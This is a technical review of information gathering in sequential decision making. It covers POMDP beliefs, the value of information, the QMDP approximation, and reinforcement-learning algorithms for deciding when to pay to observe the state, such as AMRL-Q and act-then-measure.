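# Information gathering as an action in sequential decisions

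## Hidden states, beliefs and the worth of a measurement

An agent that makes a sequence of decisions can often gather more information before it commits itself. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, cites the classic case of bridge inspection. An engineer who is unsure whether a section needs repair can inspect it, but the inspection closes the bridge and costs money. Information gathering is then an action like any other, which takes time and money and which the agent has to weigh against acting at once on what it already knows.

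Researchers in statistics, operations research and computer science have built many formal models of this choice. The models differ in what a measurement returns (the state of the world, the reward, the best action, a test result), what the agent gives up to get it, and what the agent is trying to achieve. Veiga and Renoux (2023), in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, distinguish problems where information is a means to another end from those where it is the goal, such as surveillance.

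In robotics, the subject is called active sensing. Ruzena Bajcsy defined it in 1988 as the problem of "intelligent control strategies applied to the data acquisition process", where the strategies depend on how the agent currently interprets its data (reprinted in Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, *Revisiting Active Perception*, 2016). *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (Bajcsy, 1989) counts an ordinary camera as active if the system changes its settings on purpose, even though the camera, unlike radar, sends out no signal. A camera that follows a preset path does not qualify, however many views it collects. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) considers sensing active only when the robot chooses a movement partly for the evidence it is expected to provide.

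The movement may also change the world. Bajcsy and colleagues describe a robot that is making a salad and cannot find the knife because a bowl hides it. The robot can look from another side or push things around on the table. Pushing the bowl is a control action (one that changes the state of the world), but its only purpose here is to reveal what is hidden. Veiga and Renoux point out that an active perceiver must also be able to skip a measurement when the information is not worth the action. To judge that, the agent needs a way to put information and reward on the same scale.

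### States, observations and beliefs

The simplest model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has sets of states and actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The agent sees the state before every choice. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. The expected total is the same as if rewards were not discounted but the run had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each step.

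The best attainable total from each state, $V(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The bracket, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that can solve the equation takes the action with the largest $Q$. It gains nothing from measuring the state, because it already observes it.

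In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives only an observation $o$, with a probability $O(s',a,o)$ that depends on the new state $s'$ and the action $a$ that led to it. The standard account is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), whose running example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs some memory. It does not need to store its whole history, because the belief $b$, a probability distribution over the possible states, contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state.

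After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum moves the old belief forward through the transition probabilities. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result to add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east, with the goal on square 3. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal. After the move but before the observation, square 1 has probability 0.067, squares 2 and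 4 have 0.3 each, and the goal has 0.333. The observation rules out the goal, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736, so the agent is now fairly sure that it is against the east wall, although it has only made the same uninformative-looking observation twice.

Beliefs can now take the place of states in the Bellman equation:

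$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief. No term here marks any action as a measurement. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as an important feature of the model, because in general every action has both kinds of effect. A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns from the crash where it is. Information earns its keep through the sum over observations: different observations lead to different beliefs, and the agent can fit its next action to each.

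### What a measurement is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard quantified the value of information in 1966. Wei (2024) restates his definition in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, where the value of perfect information is the reward that a decision maker would give up for a clairvoyant's answer. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work covers observations that are only correlated with the state. In both cases, the value is the expected reward of acting after the result minus the expected reward of acting without it. This value excludes the price of the measurement, so the agent should buy the measurement when its value is higher than its price.

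Suppose that the state is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The agent acts once and receives a reward of 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without a measurement, it should choose the action that matches A, which gives an average reward of 0.8. A perfect measurement raises the average reward to 1, so the measurement is worth 0.2.

Now take a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever state holds.

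- It indicates A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of A is then 0.72/0.74, about 0.97, and the agent bets on A.
- It indicates B with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The probability of B is then 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, and the agent switches to B.

The agent wins in the cases where the test is right, 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 in all, so the test is worth 0.10.

With a test that is right 70% of the time, a result of A raises the probability of A to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. A result of B lowers it only to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The agent bets on A in both cases and earns 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, the same as without the test, so the test is worth nothing. A test of accuracy $q$ can change the bet only if $0.2q>0.8(1-q)$, or $q>0.8$, and its value is then $q-0.8$.

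The 70% test still reduces the agent's uncertainty. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is $\sum_s b(s)\log_2(1/b(s))$, and the test lowers it on average from 0.722 bits to 0.645, a drop of about 0.077 bits. An agent with a belief-dependent reward, one that rewards certainty itself, could therefore have reason to buy this test, while an agent that cares only about the bet has none.

Two 70% tests have value together, although each alone is worth zero. Assume that their errors are independent given the state. If both results are B, the joint probabilities are 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 for state A and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 for state B. The agent should then switch to B, which gains 0.098 − 0.072 = 0.026 over betting on A. A is still more likely after any other pair of results, so the two tests together are worth 0.026.

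| Measurement | Expected reward | Value of information | Average fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – | – |
| One test, 70% accurate | 0.80 | 0 | 0.077 |
| Two tests, 70% accurate | 0.826 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| One test, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.358 |
| Perfect measurement | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.722 |

The second 70% test lowers entropy slightly less than the first, but it adds all of the value. An agent that evaluates measurements one at a time, and takes only those that are worthwhile on their own, would never take the first test.

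It also matters whether the agent can see the first result before buying the second test. If each 70% test costs 0.015, buying both in advance costs 0.030, more than the 0.026 they bring. But the second test can change the bet only if the first result is B, which happens 38% of the time, so the agent can stop after an A. The average cost is then 1.38 × 0.015, or about 0.021, which leaves a small profit of 0.005. The agent would miss this profit if it considered only a single test or a fixed bundle of two.

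Control actions can combine in the same way. Spaan describes a toy problem, due to Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell, in which the agent lands in one of two states that look the same but require different actions to reach the reward. The best plan is to take a certain action twice. The first step takes the agent to a spot whose appearance reveals which of the two states it left, and the second returns it to that state, so only its belief has changed.

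### Why free information cannot hurt

The lowest value in the table is zero, and this holds well beyond the example. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the short proof that I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent that measures can choose the best action for each result, while an agent that doesn't must choose one action for all possible results. The agent that measures can still choose the same action every time, so the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. The two are equal when one action is best whatever the result, as with the 70% test. Skyrms found a version of the theorem in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

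The value of a measurement can also be seen on a graph. In the two-state example, if $p$ is the probability of A, the agent earns $\max(p,1-p)$, a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at $p=0.5$. A measurement splits the present belief into several possible later beliefs, whose average, weighted by their probabilities, is the present belief. The 90% test splits 0.8 into 0.97 and 0.31, which lie on different arms of the V. At $p=0.8$, the straight line between those two points on the curve has a height of 0.90, which is 0.10 above the curve, and this gap is the value of the test. The 70% test splits 0.8 into 0.90 and 0.63. Both lie on the right arm, which is straight, so there is no gap and the test has no value.

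A curve is convex if a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best value in a POMDP is a convex function of the belief for any finite number of steps to go. A complete plan fixes an action for every possible sequence of observations. The expected reward of following one plan is an average over the possible starting states, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The best value at each belief is the highest of these linear functions, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex. Wei states the consequence for long-run planning, which is that an agent that plans to use its future observations can expect at least as much reward as one that plans as if none would come.

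Wei also gives an upper bound on the advantage, which grows with the square root of the information gained. For a single bet that pays 0 or 1, the same argument caps the value of the 70% test at about 0.33, but its true value is zero. A measurement that yields no information is therefore worthless, but a large drop in entropy does not guarantee more reward.

Skyrms spells out the conditions for Good's theorem. The measurement must not change the state. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its belief correctly and then choose the best action.

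The theorem also depends on the decision theory used, and it fails in Richard Jeffrey's, which rates an act partly by what the act is evidence for. Skyrms uses the example of Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. An agent who follows Jeffrey's theory refuses a free look inside, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box is empty. Finally, the theorem is about an agent on its own. An insurer who knows that a customer has taken a medical test may change the terms, so even a free test can leave the customer worse off.

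### The QMDP rule and its blind spot

The belief version of the Bellman equation handles all of this correctly, but solving it takes a lot of computation. At each step, the simplest exact method builds every plan that combines a first action with one of the old plans for each possible observation. With 3 actions, 5 observations and 10 old plans worth keeping, that makes 3 × 10⁵ = 300,000 candidates for a single extra step. Many planners therefore use approximations.

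One of the most common is the QMDP rule, which later authors trace to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It solves the MDP as if the state were visible and then averages the resulting action values over the belief:

$$a_{\text{QMDP}}(b)=\arg\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

The average accounts for the agent's present uncertainty, but the values being averaged come from a problem in which the state is visible. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after the next step. Under that assumption, the agent has no reason to give up reward for information, because it will learn the state anyway.

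In the two-state bet, the QMDP rule can lead the agent to wait for ever. Let the agent also have the option to wait a step at no charge, or to pay 0.02 for the 90% test, and let $\gamma$ be 0.95. Under the rule, waiting is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which is calculated as if the agent will know the state by then. Testing is worth 0.93 and betting on A 0.80, so the agent waits. Waiting doesn't change its belief, so it makes the same choice at every step and earns nothing. Testing once and then betting would have earned 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.835 on average.

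QMDP never takes an action for the sake of the information it provides. Spaan and Wei both write that it takes no information-gathering actions, but this is not strictly true. Without the option to wait, QMDP would take the test in this example, but only because the test would be the way to reach the next step with the smallest penalty. It would choose a coin flip with a penalty of 0.01 over a perfect measurement with a penalty of 0.02.

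*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the QMDP value as an upper bound on the true one, so any error is an overestimate. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) has a small problem in which the best achievable value is 0.5 but QMDP assigns $\gamma$ to one of the actions. A refinement, the fast informed bound, assumes that the agent sees each state one step late. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that, from the same starting values, a step of this method gives an estimate no higher than a step of QMDP and no lower than a step of the exact calculation. In the small problem, the fast informed bound still ranks the same wrong action first.

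### Two uses of a measurement

So far, the agent has known the model, including the accuracy of its test, and has used the test result to choose its next action. Often the agent does not know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the reliability of its sensors. It can then also use measurements to learn the model.

An observation can be useful in one of these ways but not the other. Suppose the agent in the two-state bet does not know whether its test is right 90% or 70% of the time, and considers both equally likely. For a single bet, the test is equivalent to one with 80% accuracy, which is worth zero by the formula above. But suppose the agent faces 100 such bets, each with a fresh state, and the test costs 0.05 per use. If the agent knew it had the good test, it would gain 0.10 − 0.05 on each bet, or 5 in all. If it knew it had the bad one, it would never buy it. Before the first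 bet, knowing which test it has is therefore worth 2.5 on average. To find out, the agent could buy the test a few times and pay to see the true state after each of those bets, when seeing it can no longer improve that bet.

In theory, one framework can cover both uses. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) treats the unknown model as a part of the hidden state that never changes, so the agent's belief covers the state and the model together. The value of information is then defined as before. The agent doesn't have to learn the model exactly. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, it can act sensibly once all the likely models lead to the same action, just as the 70% test is useless when both of its results lead to the same action.

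This larger POMDP is intractable in practice, and approximating it brings back the earlier problem. Doshi-Velez and colleagues choose among ordinary actions by averaging each action's value over the belief about models. They point out that this resembles QMDP, with models in place of states, because it assumes that uncertainty about the model will disappear after the next step. It therefore places no value on the information an action would provide about the model.

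What the agent learns about the state goes out of date as the state changes, while a fact about a fixed model stays useful for as long as the agent keeps acting. A single measurement may provide both kinds of knowledge. In the ACNO-MDP, for example, the agent at each step either gives up some reward to see the exact state or sees nothing. Early in learning, observing the state can be worth the lost reward because it improves the model, even when it would not change the next action.

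## Learning when to pay to see the state

The ACNO-MDP, short for "action-contingent noiselessly observable" MDP, puts ordinary reward and the cost of measurements into one objective. At every step the agent chooses a pair $(a,m)$. The control action $a$ changes the state and earns a reward, as in any MDP. The choice $m$ determines what the agent sees afterwards. If $m=1$, it sees the exact new state and pays $c$. If $m=0$, it pays nothing and receives an empty observation. The agent tries to maximise

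$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)-c\,m_t\big)\Big].$$

Nam, Fleming and Brunskill named the model in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (2021). They motivated it with intensive care, where laboratory tests guide treatment but burden the patient and the hospital. The same trade-off arises when a phone app drains the battery each time it reads a sensor.

Measurements in this model never affect the state, so the transition probabilities are the same whether or not the agent looks. This makes the belief easy to update. After a measurement, the observed state has probability 1. After a blind action ($m=0$), the agent can only update its old belief using the transition probabilities. If measurements are free, the agent can look at every step and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) places the model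 in a wider class where each action has its own probability of revealing the state. In an ACNO-MDP, that probability is always 0 or 1.

The methods below are for reinforcement learning, where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience.

### Why AMRL-Q stops measuring

Q-learning, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step it moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) adapted Q-learning to paid measurements, calling the result AMRL-Q, in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*.

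Their table has an entry for every state and every pair $(a,m)$. The agent also counts the transitions it has measured, which gives it an estimated model $\hat P$. When it measures, it adds the true next state to the counts. When it doesn't, it draws a next state at random from $\hat P$ and carries on as if it had seen that state. The update is the same in both cases:

$$Q(s,(a,m))\leftarrow Q(s,(a,m))+\alpha\Big[r-c\,m+\gamma\max_{a',m'}Q(s',(a',m'))-Q(s,(a,m))\Big].$$

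Suppose the agent knows it is in state $s$ and its model has become accurate. Its average reward for action $a$ is the same whether or not it measures, and the drawn state $s'$ has the same distribution as the real one. The targets for $m=0$ and $m=1$ therefore differ on average only by $c$, so the entry for not measuring settles exactly $c$ above the entry for measuring. This happens for every action, however useful a measurement would be.

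AMRL-Q's mistake is in the maximum it takes when updating its values. After an action without a measurement, the update uses the value of the best action for the drawn state, as if the agent were really in that state. Only a measurement should justify using that value, but AMRL-Q uses it whether or not the agent measures, so it cancels out of the comparison between the two.

In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) make the same criticism of a slightly different algorithm, which they attribute to a 2021 version of the paper. This algorithm assumes the most likely next state instead of drawing one. After every step, it updates both entries with the same reward and next state, so each update builds in the gap of $c$. The most likely state can also be a poor guess, since it is right only about one time in $N$ when an action has $N$ almost equally likely outcomes.

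AMRL-Q measures early in training because the entries for measuring start at a small positive number, typically 0.1, while the others start at zero. It is right to stop measuring later in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because an agent that has learned the model can predict everything. In a deterministic chain of 11 states, AMRL-Q replaced all its measurements with predictions in fewer than 30 episodes. Bellinger and colleagues also used the frozen lake, a standard test in which the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes in the ice. On a deterministic 8 × 8 lake, AMRL-Q was taking 18.5 steps per episode by the end of training, against 14.0 for ordinary Q-learning, but it measured only 10.5 times, while Q-learning had to measure at every step.

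Learning when to measure is harder when moves have random outcomes. On the slippery lake, where the ice can push the agent sideways, Bellinger and colleagues had to start the entries for measuring at 10, ten times the largest reward, so that the agent would measure for long enough to learn the model. It still began to give up measuring after about 1,000 episodes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, explain why this is a mistake. An agent that measures rewards can stop once it has learned their averages, but one that measures the state may have to continue indefinitely, because even with a perfect model it cannot work out where a random move has taken it.

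*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) drops the table and the guessed states and uses standard deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. An agent that skips a measurement receives the last measured state again, with a flag marking it as stale. The network then learns from the rewards that actually follow when the agent acts on old information, so skipping a measurement no longer automatically looks better than taking one.

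The flag does not show how many blind actions the network has taken since its last measurement. After one blind action or two, the network receives the same input, which is the last measured state and a flag of 0. A deterministic network without memory must therefore either measure after a single blind action or never measure again.

Both patterns appeared in the experiments. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, it measured at every other step. When each measurement reduced the return by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the median of the best returns was 190.03, 180.07 or 170.10, respectively, almost exactly 200 minus the deduction for 100 measurements. In a lunar landing task, the agent measured at every step at first, then at every other step, and not at all close to the ground. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, needed only a few measurements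 per episode in CartPole. But its results varied more between trials, and on the harder tasks this variation lowered its average performance considerably.

### Observing first and planning afterwards

Nam and colleagues avoid AMRL-Q's mistake by keeping the belief and giving it to a general POMDP planner. Their main method, observe-before-planning, has two phases. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent measures at every step and counts the transitions and rewards. It then stops exploring, and the planner uses the estimated model to decide how to act and when to measure. The data from measured steps also apply to unmeasured ones, because measuring doesn't affect the transitions.

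This makes learning much easier than in a general POMDP, where the agent can never be certain which states it has visited. Earlier guarantees for learning in POMDPs assumed that observations carry some information about the state. A blind action violates this assumption because its observation is empty in every state. Nam and colleagues don't need the assumption, because their agent can choose to see the state while it learns.

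Their proof first bounds how accurate the estimated transitions and rewards must be for the planned policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. It then works out how often the agent must try each action in each state to reach that accuracy. Finally, it uses a known exploration algorithm, EULER, to bound the number of episodes that this takes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards up to $R_{\max}$, the number of episodes is, with high probability, at most of the order

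$$\frac{S^5A^2H^5R_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee assumes a planner that is itself close to optimal. It also leaves out what the agent spends on measurements while it explores, which Nam and colleagues acknowledge could be a lot.

The bound shows that the number of episodes grows polynomially, but it is far too large to help choose how many episodes to run. Nam and colleagues' main experiment simulates a patient with sepsis, with 720 states, three treatments that can each be on or off, and five steps per episode. For this task, $S^5A^2H^5$ is above $10^{19}$, whereas they used 1,000 episodes of exploration.

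They also replaced the near-optimal planner with POMCP, which estimates an action's value by simulating many possible continuations. The reward is 0 if the patient dies, 1 if the patient is discharged, and 0.25 for every other step. The table gives the average discounted return, with measurement costs subtracted.

| Method | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe-before-planning | 0.740 | 0.754 |
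| Observe-while-planning | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| Recurrent network for general POMDPs | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Measure at every step | 0.638 | 0.492 |

Observe-while-planning uses POMCP from the start and improves the model as it goes. It can update the model only after two measurements in a row, because each update needs both the start and end states of a transition. It collected more reward than observe-before-planning during the first 1,000 episodes, when observe-before-planning was losing reward by measuring the state at every step, but it finished well behind.

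A policy that keeps the patient in hospital for all five steps earns 0.693, and only observe-before-planning did better. Each average comes from three training runs. The return of observe-before-planning was 0.014 higher when measurements carried a larger penalty. An optimal policy's return cannot rise with the penalty, but the difference is within the standard errors.

For continuous states, where counting visits is impossible, Nam and colleagues built the measurement rule into a neural network that tracks the belief as a set of sampled states. Every sample moves to the observed state after a measurement, and the samples move according to a learned model after an action without one. In CartPole and in a hill-walking task, this agent reached a better final policy than a network designed for general POMDPs, in about half the training time. An agent that always measured learned at least as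 fast but ended with a lower return.

### Choosing the control action before the measurement

A general POMDP planner requires a lot of computation and does not exploit the fact that measurements leave the state unchanged. Krale and colleagues use this fact to split the decision in two. Under their act-then-measure rule, the agent first chooses the control action with the QMDP rule, as if it would see every later state for free. It then decides whether seeing the next state is worth the cost.

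For the second step, the agent predicts its next belief $b'$ and finds the choice $\tilde a_b$ that is best on average over $b'$. It would have to make this choice if it did not look. The measuring value is

$$MV(b,a)=-c+\gamma\sum_{s}b'(s)\Big[\max_{\tilde a}Q(s,\tilde a)-Q(s,\tilde a_b)\Big],$$

and the agent measures if this is at least zero. The bracket is the reward that it would lose in state $s$ by acting on the average instead of on the truth. In the two-state bet of the previous section, with $\gamma=1$, the measuring value is $0.2-c$. AMRL-Q has no counterpart to the bracket. Krale and colleagues compare the measuring value to the quantity that Doshi-Velez and colleagues use for policy queries, in which an agent pays an expert for the best action.

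The QMDP rule still doesn't account for the reward lost to future observations when choosing the control action. The agent may therefore choose an action with slightly higher rewards even if it leads to a place where the agent has to keep giving up reward to know where it is.

### How much the rule can lose

Krale and colleagues prove an upper bound on this loss. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return when each measurement reduces the reward by $c$, and $V_0$ the best possible return when measurements are free.

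1. Costs can only lower the return, so $V^*\le V_0$.
2. With free measurements, looking at every step and acting by the QMDP rule is optimal, because the agent always knows the state. The same behaviour at price $c$ earns $V_0-\sum_t\gamma^tc$.
3. Act-then-measure uses the same rule for control actions but decides for itself when to look. If it calculates the value of looking and of not looking exactly, it makes the best possible use of measurements given those control actions. It therefore earns at least as much as an agent that always looks.

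Together, these steps give

$$V^*-V_{\text{ATM}}\le\sum_t\gamma^tc,$$

which is $c/(1-\gamma)$ for a task that never ends. The agent can lose no more than the price of measuring at every step.

No smaller bound holds in general, as an example from Krale and colleagues shows. The agent chooses between a safe route and one that needs measurements. The safe route leads to a state that gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ for any action, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The other leads at random to one of two states, each of which gives a reward of 1 for a different action. The QMDP rule selects the second route, because an agent that knew the state would always get 1 there.

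Suppose one of the two states is drawn at random after every step, so that each measurement is out of date one step later. As long as $c$ is below $\gamma/2$, measuring is better than guessing, so the agent pays for a new measurement at every step to gain an advantage of only $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the agent's loss approaches the bound.

How informative the bound is depends on the size of the rewards. With $c=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.95$, it is $0.05/0.05=1.0$. In the previous example, the safe route is worth almost 19, so a loss of 1.0 is small. In the frozen lake, reaching the goal is worth only 1, so the bound allows the agent to lose all of it. The bound is a little tighter if we account for the fact that frozen lake episodes end. If an agent that always looks would take 20 steps, it is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 0.64. In a deterministic task with a single starting state,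 the rule loses nothing because the agent never needs to look.

The third step of the proof needs the exact value of acting without measuring, which the formula for the measuring value doesn't always give. The formula adds up what the agent could earn from each state if it knew that state, so it assumes that the uncertainty will soon disappear by itself. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (2023) extends the method to agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities and makes this assumption explicit, with a measurement rule that treats all uncertainty as resolved after two steps.

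The formula is not always exact, although Krale and colleagues treat it as such. It fails in the two-state bet with free waiting, where the QMDP rule always waits. Let $\gamma$ be 0.95 again, and let the agent pay 0.05 to see the state after a wait. The formula gives a measuring value of 0.95 × (1 − 0.95) − 0.05 = −0.0025, because it is calculated as if an agent that waits once more will know the state anyway. The agent therefore waits forever and never measures. But measuring now is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and measuring one step later is worth only 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the agent should measure at once.

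### Dyna-ATMQ and its experiments

Krale and colleagues turned the rule into a learning algorithm called Dyna-ATMQ. It tracks the belief with 100 sampled states and keeps one table of action values, weighting each update by the probability of the state. It counts a transition only if the state before it was known and the state after it was measured. An optimistic bonus raises the value of rarely tried actions and fades out over the first 20 counted transitions for each state-action pair.

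The decision to measure reflects both uses of information. If the agent knows its state and has counted fewer than 20 uses of the action there, it measures to learn the model. Otherwise it measures only if the measuring value is at least zero. After each real step, the agent also makes 25 practice updates on simulated steps. These updates matter because the measuring value depends on having accurate values even for actions that the agent may never choose. Krale and colleagues call the version without practice updates ATMQ.

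Their first test has a known answer. From the start, one action leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad state with probability 0.2. Repeating the action ends the episode, with a reward of 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one. Another action takes the agent back to the start. An agent that never looks earns 0.8 on average. An agent that looks can go back whenever it finds itself in the bad state. Without discounting, its expected return $V$ satisfies

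$$V=-c+0.8\times1+0.2\,V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=1-1.25c.$$

This is at least 0.8 when $c\le0.16$. The table shows the average return after training, with the average number of measurements per episode in brackets.

| | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.10 | Cost 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.94 (1.25) | 0.875 (1.25) | 0.80 (0) |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.82 (0.16) |
| ATMQ | 0.94 (1.30) | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.11) |
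| Observe-before-planning | 0.94 (1.18) | 0.81 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| AMRL-Q | 0.82 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.78 (0) |

AMRL-Q never measured the state, as expected from its update rule. At a measurement cost of 0.10, only Dyna-ATMQ came close to the best possible return. Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure is an average over the last 50 episodes of five training runs. For example, AMRL-Q's true average is 0.80 in every column, so the deviations to 0.82 and 0.78 are sampling noise.

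All the algorithms stopped measuring at some prices below 0.16. Krale and colleagues suggest small errors in the learned values as a possible cause. The discount factor may also have contributed, because the threshold of 0.16 assumes no discounting and they ran the algorithms with $\gamma=0.95$. With discounting, the time spent going back to the start reduces the return, and the same calculation puts the threshold at about 0.137.

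The second test was a 4 × 4 frozen lake with a measurement cost of 0.05. On deterministic ice, every method reached the goal without measuring and earned 1.00. On "semi-slippery" ice, the agent moves in the direction it chose but has an even chance of sliding two squares instead of one. ATMQ earned 0.75 there with 2.65 measurements per episode, and Dyna-ATMQ earned 0.65 with 2.95. AMRL-Q earned 0.41 and observe-before-planning 0.40, both without measuring. This is the clearest result in favour of act-then-measure, although it again comes from five runs. The practice updates that helped in the first test seem to have lowered the return here.

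The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the rivals. To make the observe-before-planning code run on the lake, Krale and colleagues replaced its exploration method and stopped the planner from giving blind actions a negative value, which they say may bias it against measuring. Its failure to measure on the lake may therefore be due partly to the adaptation. They set AMRL-Q's initial values for measuring to 0.1, whereas Bellinger and colleagues had needed 10 on slippery ice. No tuning would make AMRL-Q measure permanently, but Krale, Simão and Jansen (2022) concede in an earlier version of the work, *The Value of Measuring in Q-learning for Markov Decision Processes*, that tuning it for each task would have improved its results slightly.

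On fully slippery ice, where the agent is equally likely to move as intended or to either side, every method failed, with returns between 0.02 and 0.04. It is hard to tell whether the algorithms or the task caused the failure. The penalty for twenty measurements equals the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that needs many corrections has little to gain from measuring.

Krale and colleagues also tried larger semi-slippery lakes. Both act-then-measure versions earned rapidly lower returns as the lakes grew, but their returns stayed above zero on much larger lakes than AMRL-Q could handle. The Dyna-ATMQ figures on these lakes come from a single run, and observe-before-planning was too slow to test.

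### What later work found

Rawashdeh (2025), in *Optimizing Algorithms for Mobile Health Interventions with Active Querying Optimization*, reports that the Q-learning in act-then-measure tends to be unstable when data are sparse and noisy. Health apps produce such data, though they are a natural use for the model because each measurement is a survey that the user has to fill in. Gao and colleagues add that act-then-measure has only been worked out for small, discrete sets of states, and that Nam and colleagues' neural network needs more data than many health applications can supply. They also object to treating each measurement as a fixed, immediate penalty, because a survey may instead make the user less responsive later.

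Planning has improved since Nam and colleagues used POMCP. *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that receive noisy observations and can also pay to see the exact state. A request could return any of the states, so a search tree that branches on every answer grows very quickly. The paper's planner avoids this growth by searching a graph instead, and its plans provably come within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It compared well with POMCP in the paper's experiments.

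Looking further ahead can also improve the QMDP rule. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, plan with full beliefs for $d$ steps before applying the QMDP rule. They show that QMDP is exact for the part of the value that is linear in the belief, so all of its error comes from the curved part, which is also the source of the value of information. Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the worst-case error by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.95$ it takes 14 steps to halve it.

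## Planning when to look

An agent that already knows the transition probabilities looks at the state only to choose better actions, so it just has to plan how long it can act before looking again.

In 1993, Hansen and Cohen worked through a small maintenance problem in *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*. A process drifts at random through five states, numbered 0 to 4, and stays in state 4 until the agent restarts it. Each step in state 4 costs 2, a restart costs 3 and a look costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that starts in state 0 and looks at every step has an expected total cost of 21.06, 20 of which comes from looking. Under the best schedule, the agent waits 11 steps after seeing state 0, 8 after state 1, 5 after state 2 and 2 after state 3, which lowers the expected total to 4.98.

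Hansen's *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (1994) presents a planner that chooses how long to wait between looks based on the state and the penalty for looking. It is an "anytime" planner, which means it can stop early and still return a usable plan.

In the maintenance problem, the agent only waits between looks. If an agent can instead choose a new action at every step between looks, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some models avoid this growth by making the agent repeat one action until the next look.

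### What the agent knows between looks

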